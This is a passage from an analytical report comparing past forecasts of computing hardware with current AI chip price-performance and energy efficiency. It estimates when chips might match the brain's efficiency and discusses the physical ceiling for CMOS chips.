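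On this measure, Moravec's forecast was about right, and the hardware arrived four years early. Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of about 100. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2037, 17 years later than he forecast. The AI Impacts forecast is hard to score because the hardware now meets most of the required range but not the top of it, so whether it has reached the brain's level depends on which estimate of the brain is right.

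This measure makes the forecasts look better in some ways. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip without the rest of the computer. It also counts operations on short numbers, whereas Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic so that old and new hardware can be compared. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H200 at 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. At the $26,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the H100 and H200 in 2025, $1,000 buys only 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, nearly 40 times less than Moravec required. But this comparison is harsh, because data-centre chips carry high profit margins and are designed mainly for shorter numbers. The best of the cheap hardware AI Impacts considered in 2017 already gave 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for $1,000.

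### What the price of hardware did not predict

Moravec also predicted what machines would be able to do. He described human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic and memorisation lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He wrote that the flood, at its current rate, would cover the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048.

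Hardware alone could not have produced this sequence. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) list of supercomputers gives the speed of KAIROS, a French machine, as 3.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about thirty times Moravec's figure for the brain. KAIROS ranked only 446th in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). Hundreds of computers therefore exceed his estimate, but what they can do depends on the programs they run.

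The dates when machines gained particular abilities surprised even people who knew the hardware trends. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, skilled generalists known as superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. AI systems achieved that result in July 2025. The order in which machines gain abilities is just as hard to predict from hardware prices. Machines seem to have come much further in conversation than in hand-eye coordination, though Moravec placed both among the hardest abilities for machines to match.

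He deserves credit for predicting, more generally, that AI progress would speed up as researchers got faster machines. He blamed the slow progress between 1960 and 1990 on their computers, which stayed at about a million instructions per second throughout. He also predicted that manufacturers would process large training sets on supercomputers at the factory and then copy the results into many smaller machines. Companies now develop and distribute AI models in much this way.

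Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come from scanning and modelling the brain, and the Computerwoche timeline has computers simulating an entire human brain by 2025, which did not happen. AI Impacts objects that he argued only that such software would develop fast, without comparing its pace with that of hardware or measuring it in years. His best-known prediction about computers' abilities, that one will pass the Turing test by 2029 by conversing indistinguishably from a person, could still come true. If it does, the computer will have run on more expensive hardware than he forecast and passed without the whole-brain simulation he expected by 2025.

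### Why price and energy can part

A chip's price includes design costs, manufacturing and the seller's profit, none of which affects how much energy the chip uses. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought 15% more computation while the energy per operation stayed the same. Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturers, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin. Operators can also save energy on each operation by running chips at a lower voltage and speed, but they must then buy more chips to do the same work.

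The two trends have recently diverged in supercomputing. The most efficient machine on TOP500's *November 2020* (2020) list performed 26.2 billion FLOP per joule, and the leader on TOP500's *June 2024* (2024) list reached 72.7 billion. KAIROS took first place in November 2025 with 73.3 billion and still held it in June 2026. The highest efficiency on the list therefore rose by less than 1% between June 2024 and June 2026. Over much of that period, the amount of AI computation a dollar buys roughly doubled. Part of the difference arises because the supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit numbers, while AI chips have improved most at calculations with shorter numbers.

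Hardware can therefore meet Moravec's forecast on price while still using more energy than the brain. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman reports that the H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would require 71 watts, about three and a half times the brain's 20 watts. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ would require 7,100 watts.

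### Testing trends on past data

One success and one failure are weak evidence of whether extrapolation works in general. Researchers have tested it with backtests, in which they fit a trend to the data available at some past date and compare its forecast with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It compares six formulas for the cost of one unit. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses annual production instead of cumulative production. The other three are a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag and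 two formulas that combine simpler ones.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One combined formula, by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. Forecast error depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the law. The square root of the error in log cost grew by about 0.025 a year, whichever law was used.

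The two leading laws, Moore's and Wright's, perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years. Cumulative production then doubles every ln 2 / g years, and cost falls by the same proportion with each doubling, which is Wright's law with exponent a/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that errors from the two laws nearly always have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

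Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production suddenly speeds up or slows down, and AI chips may be such a case. Quarterly spending on them rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Wright's law implies that improvement should speed up with this surge and will slow if spending stops growing. Moore's law implies that the rate of improvement won't change in either case.

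### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error band around such a forecast should be. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In a random walk with drift, the log cost changes each year by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n whose typical size is K. Each shock has a permanent effect, so errors accumulate, unlike in the usual method of fitting a straight line, where one year's shock doesn't affect later years.

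Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon and shrinks with more data. The first fraction accounts for the need to estimate K too. For a ten-year forecast, the whole expression is 60 with five yearly changes of data and about 19 with sixteen.

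Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the implied size, because a year of fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. They added a parameter, θ, to correct for this, and a value of 0.63 fitted the errors well at nearly every horizon. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but the evidence for this appears only at horizons beyond 11 years.

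The test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded 13 whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose these exclusions using the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The model also sets no limit on how far a technology can improve. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and every two years later, and that S-shaped curves, which flatten as a technology matures, can also describe such progress.

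### A ten-year band for chip efficiency

Farmer and Lafond's method can put an error band on a forecast of operations per joule, though they tested it only on costs. The inputs are:

- Drift: 40% a year, the growth Rahman reports, or 0.336 in logarithms.
- Yearly noise: K = 0.276. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × drift.
- Data: m = 10 yearly changes, an assumption.
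- Horizon: τ = 10 years.
- Correlation between years: θ = 0.63.

The central forecast is 1.4¹⁰, a 29-fold improvement. With θ included, the variance of the error is

K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] = 0.276² × 35.3

The standard error is the square root of this, 1.64 in natural logarithms. If we treat K as known, the 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from the central forecast divided by 25 to the central forecast multiplied by 25. That is a range from a 1.2-fold improvement to a 720-fold one. Thirty years of data would narrow the range to between 2-fold and 410-fold. With ten years of data and the noise that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, 0.24, it would be 1.8-fold to 470-fold.

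A trend that looks steady on a chart could therefore still nearly stagnate over the next decade. For the AI hardware of 2026, at 10¹² FLOP per joule, the model gives about a 90% chance of closing a 3.5-fold gap within ten years (Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate), 37% for a 50-fold gap (Carlsmith's central estimate) and 4% for a 500-fold gap (Sharma's central estimate). Even with this much noise in the trend, closing the gap within ten years ranges from likely to very unlikely depending on the brain estimate used.

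### The missing forecasting questions

There appears to be no scored forecasting question or expert survey on the energy efficiency of AI or on when it will match the brain's. The nearest questions concern price or speed. The 2022 tournament asked for the lowest price of a billion FLOP per second in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers with those of Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters' median answers implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. At the recent growth rate reported by Epoch AI, the price would halve every 1.7 years, but three years of data on AI chips are not enough to judge a forecast that runs to 2050.

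The median forecast for June 2030 on *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is 50 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, but the question doesn't mention power use. Even price forecasts can be hard to score. Another Metaculus question, *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop of computing* (2018), drew 47 forecasters and resolved as "ambiguous".

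Human judgement might not be much more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the algorithm either.

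## Extrapolating the efficiency of AI chips

Olin-Ammentorp extended the trend in the 170 accelerators he had compared with the brain, and found that a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation at some point in the next decade. He gives no probability for this forecast. He estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or uses between 0.29 and 0.029 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each operation. When he made the forecast, some of the chips that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers already approached or exceeded his lower estimate of the brain's efficiency, 3.5 trillion operations per joule.

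The multiplier circuit alone fell below 0.29 picojoules much earlier. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Bill Dally, 2023) lists the energy of basic operations on chips made with the old 45-nanometre process. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 0.2 picojoules, but reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules. Much of the progress in chip efficiency has come from cutting the energy that chips use outside the multiplication itself, which affects how far one can extend the trend.

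### Koomey's law

Koomey's law is the best-known trend in computing efficiency. *Why we can expect ever more amazing mobile computing devices* (Jonathan Koomey, 2010) reported that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) rounded this to 18 months. Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016) put the total gain by 2000 at more than ten-billion-fold.

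Koomey's law stopped holding around 2000, about a decade before it became well known. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explains that his original paper did not examine the years after 2000 in detail. When he returned to the same data, he found that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years in that period. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, in which each generation of smaller transistors also ran at a lower voltage. The energy needed to switch a transistor depends on the square of the voltage, so efficiency improved much more slowly once engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage.

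A forecaster in 2000 who expected efficiency to keep doubling every 1.5 years would have predicted a gain of 2^(20/1.5), or about 10,000 times, by 2020. "Efficiency's brief reprieve" (Koomey, 2015) gives a doubling time of 2.7 years after 2000, which makes the gain 2^(20/2.7), or about 170 times. The forecast would have been 60 times too high, or 34 times too high with the unrounded doubling time of 1.6 years.

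The figure of 170 is partly a projection, since Koomey relied on the chip maker AMD's plans for the years up to 2020. But other data support it. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.7 years in a dataset of 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for the most efficient conventional supercomputers that imply a doubling time of 2.6 years between 2013 and 2023.

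Farmer and Lafond's error band would have done better than the point forecast. With 54 years of data, and the amount of noise they associate with such fast progress, the 95% band for 2020 runs from a 58-fold to a 1.8-million-fold gain. The actual gain falls inside the band, although the model gives only about a 6% chance of a result that low. A band this wide is hard to use for planning, but it would have shown that the trend might not last.

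### Why the published rates differ

| Trend | Yearly improvement | Doubling time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey, to 2000 | 1.54 times | 1.6 years | Computers at full output |
| Koomey, after 2000 | 1.29 times | 2.7 years | Computers at full output |
| Epoch AI, 2010–2023 | 1.26 times | 3.0 years | AI chips, 32-bit numbers |
| Rahman, 2024 | 1.40 times | 2.1 years | Leading AI chips |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 1.34 times | 2.4 years | Large AI supercomputers, 16-bit numbers |

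Epoch AI's longer series for AI chips gives the slowest rate, largely because it holds the number format fixed at 32 bits and so leaves out the gains from switching to shorter numbers. Chips with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, run on average about 8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones. Rahman considers only the leading chips and quotes their efficiency for 16-bit numbers on tensor cores.

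Pilz and colleagues also count the power used for networking and cooling and the power lost in conversion, which makes the efficiency much lower. The largest system in their data, xAI's Colossus, is rated at 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second and needs about 300 megawatts, so its rated efficiency is 6.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. That is about half the H100's rating, although Colossus consists of H100s and the closely related H200s.

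The wider boundary has less effect on the rate of improvement. Where owners published no power figure, Pilz and colleagues assumed that AI chips use a fixed share of the computing equipment's power, so their estimates can't reflect changes in that share. Their 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43 includes Rahman's 1.40, so the true rates may be the same.

The efficiency of the largest machines grew more slowly than the fitted trend. Colossus is over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leading system of 2019, but needs 23 times as much power. It is therefore a little more than twice as efficient after six years, whereas growth by a factor of 1.34 a year would have made it nearly six times as efficient. Two machines are weak evidence against a trend fitted to 57, but they show that the estimated growth rate depends heavily on which systems one compares.

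### Where the gains came from

Dally (2024), chief scientist at Nvidia, breaks down the company's progress by source in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*. He reports a 5,000-fold gain in the speed of Nvidia's chips and a 1,250-fold gain in their efficiency over 12 years. The efficiency gain comes to 81% a year. This is twice Rahman's rate because Dally compares 32-bit arithmetic on a chip from 2012 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 of 2024.

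His figure for the B200, 20,000 trillion operations per second, also seems to include multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives 9,000 trillion without them. Using that figure would reduce the 1,250-fold gain to about 560-fold.

Dally splits the gain in speed into factors of 32 from shorter numbers, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 3 from better manufacturing processes, 2 from skipping zeros and 2 from larger chips. These multiply to 4,800, close to his total. Efficiency rose a quarter as much as speed, which implies that the chips now draw about four times the power.

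The factor of 3 from manufacturing, mainly smaller transistors, amounts to less than 10% a year. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts this with a generation ago, when engineers relied mostly on smaller and faster circuits. Transistors can probably keep improving for a while, but they contribute too little to sustain growth of 40% a year by themselves.

The largest efficiency gain came from using shorter numbers, and little of it can be repeated. The energy of a multiplication rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 saves a factor of 16, according to a Next Platform article based on an interview with Dally. He doubted that chips would go much below 4 bits, because accuracy starts to suffer. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that some quality is lost even in going from 8 bits to 4. From 4 bits, the length can be halved only twice before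 each number is a single bit.

Complex instructions also have little efficiency left to add. Before a chip does arithmetic, it must fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. A simple multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was 20 times the energy of the arithmetic itself. One newer instruction multiplies a whole block of 8-bit numbers for 160 picojoules, which cuts the overhead to about 16% of the arithmetic's energy. Removing the remaining overhead would save only about a seventh of the total energy.

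Skipping zeros could still improve efficiency if engineers can train models that work well with more zeros in them. Current chips rely on a fixed pattern in which two of every four numbers are zero. Larger chips increase speed but don't reduce the energy used per operation.

Dally expects another factor of 10 from hardware, through better number formats, more zeros in the calculations and less movement of data. That would sustain improvement of 40% a year for about seven years. An Nvidia test chip provides some evidence that this is achievable. At the lowest voltage in its range and with half of its inputs set to zero, it reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, nearly three times Olin-Ammentorp's upper estimate for the brain. But the chip measures only 0.153 square millimetres, and a commercial product also has to use energy to move data across a large chip and in from separate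 memory.

### The chips of 2025 and 2026

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, shows how much the trend now depends on the number format. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives its power as 2,300 watts, but 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives about 1,800, so the table divides the chip's rated speeds by each figure. The 16-bit speed comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*.

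| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022), 700 watts | 1.4 | 2.9 | not supported |
| Rubin (2026), 2,300 watts | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Rubin (2026), 1,800 watts | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. The trend of 40% improvement per year would have made it 3.8 times as efficient after four years. In 8-bit arithmetic, the gain is 2.7 to 3.4 times, which is closer to the trend. Rubin beats the trend only if one compares its 4-bit operations with the H100's 8-bit ones, which gives a gain of 5 to 7 times.

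Google's chips have kept up better with 40% annual growth. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* puts the performance per watt of Ironwood, a 2025 chip, at 2.8 times that of the H100, which came out three years earlier. Growth of 40% a year would give 2.7 times. Ironwood doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, so the gain can't come from using a shorter number format than the H100's. Google's *Ironwood* claims that the chip has twice the performance per watt of its 2024 predecessor. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google claims another doubling for its 2026 chips, TPU 8t and 8i. Part of that doubling may come from a shorter number format, since SemiAnalysis notes that the 8i adds 4-bit arithmetic.

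Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still gives an efficiency improvement of roughly 40% a year. This rate is consistent with Google's claims, but it holds for Nvidia only if newer chips can use fewer bits per number.

### Rated and sustained efficiency

These figures describe what chips could do at best. Epoch AI takes the speeds in its hardware dataset from manufacturers' data sheets, which list the speed a chip would reach if its arithmetic circuits were always busy. In practice, according to Epoch AI's study of older chips, AI training runs at about 20% to 70% of the rated speed, and common supercomputing programs run at 5% to 20%.

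Pilz and colleagues assume that chips run at 40% of their rated speed during training. If Colossus ran at that speed while drawing its full 300 megawatts, it would perform 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, about a fifth of the H100's rating. The true efficiency is probably somewhat higher, because chips draw less power when they are partly idle. Even so, Sharma's figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule for realistic hardware in 2026 seems high unless it counts operations on numbers shorter than 16 bits.

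A similar problem affects the ratings of whole sites. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, rated at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, or 1.6 × 10¹² per joule. This allows 2,500 watts per chip for everything on the site, but CUDO Compute gives 2,300 watts for the chip alone. GPUs usually account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, so the site probably could not run all its chips at their rated peak at once.

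The fraction of their rated performance that AI chips reach can change. If it stayed constant, the shortfall would delay parity with brains by a fixed number of years without changing the rate of improvement. But Epoch AI found that, up to 2023, the arithmetic speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years while the speed at which they read memory doubled only every 4 years, so chips were increasingly likely to be idle while waiting for data.

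Nvidia has recently focused more on memory. Rubin reads up to 22 trillion bytes per second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100, and reads at least twice as many per watt. Nvidia claims that a Rubin system produces ten times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per megawatt as a B200 system on one large language model. This is a favourable case, but independent data show a trend in the same direction. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Operations per joule may therefore understate how fast the useful output of AI hardware is improving.

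### The crossing date

With the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule as the starting point and growth of 40% a year, the wait for the lowest brain estimate in the earlier comparison is

ln(3.5 × 10¹² / 1.4 × 10¹²) / ln(1.4) = 2.7 years

and the wait for the highest, Liang's, is

ln(4 × 10¹⁶ / 1.4 × 10¹²) / ln(1.4) = 30 years

The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates and for the slower published rates.

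| Brain estimate, operations per joule | Years at 1.26 times a year | At 1.34 | At 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10¹² (Olin-Ammentorp, low) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 × 10¹³ (Olin-Ammentorp, high) | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 × 10¹³ (Carlsmith, central) | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ (Sharma, central) | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 × 10¹⁶ (Liang) | 44 | 35 | 30 |

If efficiency grows 40% a year from October 2024, when Rahman published the trend, AI chips will pass the lowest brain estimate in 2027 and the highest in 2055. These dates are two years earlier if the growth is counted from the H100's release in 2022. If Ironwood's 2.8-fold advantage over the H100 holds for 16-bit numbers, it performs about 3.9 × 10¹² operations per joule. It would then have passed the lowest brain estimate in 2025, consistent with the trend counted from 2022. Rubin has not passed that estimate for 16-bit numbers.

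The choice of brain estimate affects the date of parity more than the rate of progress does. For Carlsmith's estimate, lowering the rate from 1.40 to 1.26 delays parity by about 5 years. At a fixed rate of 1.40, moving from the lowest brain estimate to the highest delays it by 28 years. Random variation in progress also matters less than the brain estimate, because the ten-year error band calculated earlier for chip efficiency spans a factor of about 600, while the brain estimates span a factor of 11,000.

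A severe slowdown in chip progress would change the forecast about as much as the choice of brain estimate does. If efficiency improved by only 10% a year, roughly what better manufacturing has contributed at Nvidia, chips would take 38 years instead of 11 to match the brain's efficiency under Carlsmith's estimate. Unless progress slows that much, better measurements of the brain would narrow the range of dates more than better data on chips would.

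A synaptic operation is also closer to a 4-bit multiplication than to a 16-bit one. At 4 bits, Rubin already performs at least four times as many operations per joule as Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for the brain, and it would need to become up to 2.3 times as efficient to reach his upper estimate. However, a synaptic operation stands for one multiply-and-add, which chip makers count as two operations. Correcting for this doubles the required efficiency, which adds about 2 years to each wait in the table at the fastest rate of improvement and 3 years at the slowest. Rubin would then need up to 4.6 times its present efficiency to match the upper estimate, which would take about four and a half years at 40% a year. Olin-Ammentorp's forecast of parity within a decade therefore looks likely to be correct for rated 4-bit arithmetic.

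Matching the brain in ordinary use is harder because of memory. A synapse stores its strength where it acts, but a chip has to fetch most of a large model's parameters from separate memory. Dally lists 640 picojoules for fetching a 32-bit number, so an 8-bit parameter takes 160 picojoules, about 560 times the lower estimate for a synaptic operation in the brain. Newer memory uses less energy, but chips still depend on batching to spread the energy of each fetch over many requests. Olin-Ammentorp considers memory, batching and the resources needed for learning more important than the energy of each operation.

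## The physical ceiling for conventional chips

Extrapolating the trend in AI chips gives dates for parity as late as 2055, which assumes that the chips can keep improving until then. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses physics to estimate the least energy a CMOS chip could spend on one operation. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all present digital chips. The paper concludes that such chips can reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which is roughly 200 times the efficiency of the H100 after adjusting for number format.

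### The energy of one operation

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch and when it changes the voltage on the wires between them. Ho and colleagues add the two:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

E is the energy one operation uses, so the chip performs 1/E operations per joule. The authors give a range for each of the other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Heat released when one transistor switches | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
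| N | Transistors switched, or wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C | Capacitance per metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for Q starts from the Landauer limit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor that held a bit with so little energy would soon lose the bit to random thermal motion, so the estimate allows roughly 10 to 100 times as much. The range is then widened to cover earlier published estimates.

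The estimate for N starts with a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. This circuit needs an estimated 368 transistors, reduced to 300 because engineers can usually simplify a circuit when they design it as a whole. Only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that the transistors needed to control the calculation raise the total tenfold, and that every transistor switches. The H100 gives some support for the tenfold overhead. It has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 49,000 per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need.

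The capacitance of chip wires has stayed near 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007. Thinner wires would have less capacitance but more resistance, which slows signals down. Better insulation between the wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of about 4 at most. An optimistic estimate of the ceiling uses a factor of 10 instead.

The paper's estimate leaves out leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off. Using one published figure for older transistors, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts to leakage, most of its 700-watt budget. But recent chips use FinFETs, in which the current flows through a raised fin and the gate, the electrode that controls the current, wraps around three sides of it. Using a published measurement for FinFETs, the total is about 0.01 watts. The paper concludes that leakage is negligible as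 long as the supply voltage does not fall too far.

### Combining the ranges

The answers with every input at its best value and every input at its worst differ by a factor of about 45,000. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so Ho and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates 1/E, and repeats this many times. They sampled on a logarithmic scale, which makes a value of N between 30 and 300 as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. They did not know whether some inputs tend to rise and fall together, so the computer also picked a random correlation between the inputs. They admit that this step is ad hoc, but it widens the spread, and they thought that assuming no correlation would understate the uncertainty.

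The results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule and a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 in either direction.

The paper's range for the wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, contains an error. It matches a formula with V instead of V². With V², the range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The final result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ seems unaffected. With V, the geometric mean for the wires alone would be 4.4 × 10¹⁵, and adding the transistors' energy could only lower it, so the simulation could not have produced the final result using V.

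The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the paper converts the 4-bit ceiling to 16-bit arithmetic using the rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. This makes the ceiling 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

The ceiling also limits how cheap computation can become. Most of the cost is now the chip: an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. But even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would buy only 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² 16-bit operations at the ceiling. *GATE*, the economic model of automation, uses the ceiling to cap the world's total computation. It multiplies about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule by 5 × 10²² joules a year, 1% of the energy the Earth radiates, to get about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. If those are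 16-bit operations, the cap should be 16 times lower.

### When chips would reach the ceiling

At 40% a year, the recent trend for leading AI chips, a 207-fold improvement takes ln(207) / ln(1.4) = 16 years. Chips would reach the ceiling in about 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. One standard deviation either way moves this date to 2033 or 2043. At the slowest of the published rates, 26% a year, the same improvement would take 23 years.

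Whether chips pass the brain before then depends on the brain estimate and the number format. The table shows the ceiling divided by each estimate of the brain's operations per joule. A figure below 1 means conventional chips never match the brain's efficiency.

| Brain estimate, operations per joule | 4-bit ceiling ÷ brain | 16-bit ceiling ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10¹² (Olin-Ammentorp, low) | 1,300 | 84 |
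| 3.5 × 10¹³ (Olin-Ammentorp, high) | 130 | 8 |
| 5 × 10¹³ (Carlsmith, central) | 94 | 6 |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ (Sharma, central) | 9 | 0.6 |
| 5 × 10¹⁵ (Sharma, high) | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 4 × 10¹⁶ (Liang) | 0.1 | 0.007 |

Chips have plenty of room to overtake the brain if the lower estimates of its efficiency are right. By Liang's estimate, they would reach only about an eighth of the brain's efficiency, even with 4-bit numbers. The ceiling is uncertain, so there is perhaps a 9% chance that it is above Liang's estimate.

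Whether conventional chips can reach Sharma's central estimate depends on the number format. Starting from the H100's level, extending the trend in 16-bit efficiency gives parity after 17 years, but this would require 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is above the 16-bit ceiling. The 30-year projection for Liang's estimate has the same problem. Straight-line projections of chip efficiency therefore become doubtful after about 15 years, however steady the trend has been.

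### Voltage

Supply voltage has a sixfold range, but its effect on the wire term is larger than sixfold because the formula squares it. With the other inputs at the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, the ceiling is 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 0.6 volts and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ at 0.1 volts.

Experts disagree about how low the voltage can go. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Swanson and Meindl derived a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts in 1972. But a transistor at that voltage passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex circuits from such switches. Zhai and colleagues found in 2005 that energy use was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits run so slowly that the extra energy leaked during each operation exceeds the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Others argue that practical chips need at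 least 0.5 volts.

The model is therefore somewhat inconsistent. It assumes voltages stay high enough to ignore leakage, but nearly 40% of its sampled voltages are below 0.2 volts, where leakage matters most.

McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, give some reason to think very low voltages are possible. They studied logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits, at roughly 0.08 to 0.13 volts. A working gate pushes a sagging signal back towards a clean 0 or 1. At such low voltages, small manufacturing differences between transistors often stop it from doing so, and engineers had assumed that one failed gate would ruin the whole circuit. In simulations of four kinds of adder and multiplier, the researchers found instead that

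P(circuit fails) ≈ c × N × P(gate fails)ᵏ

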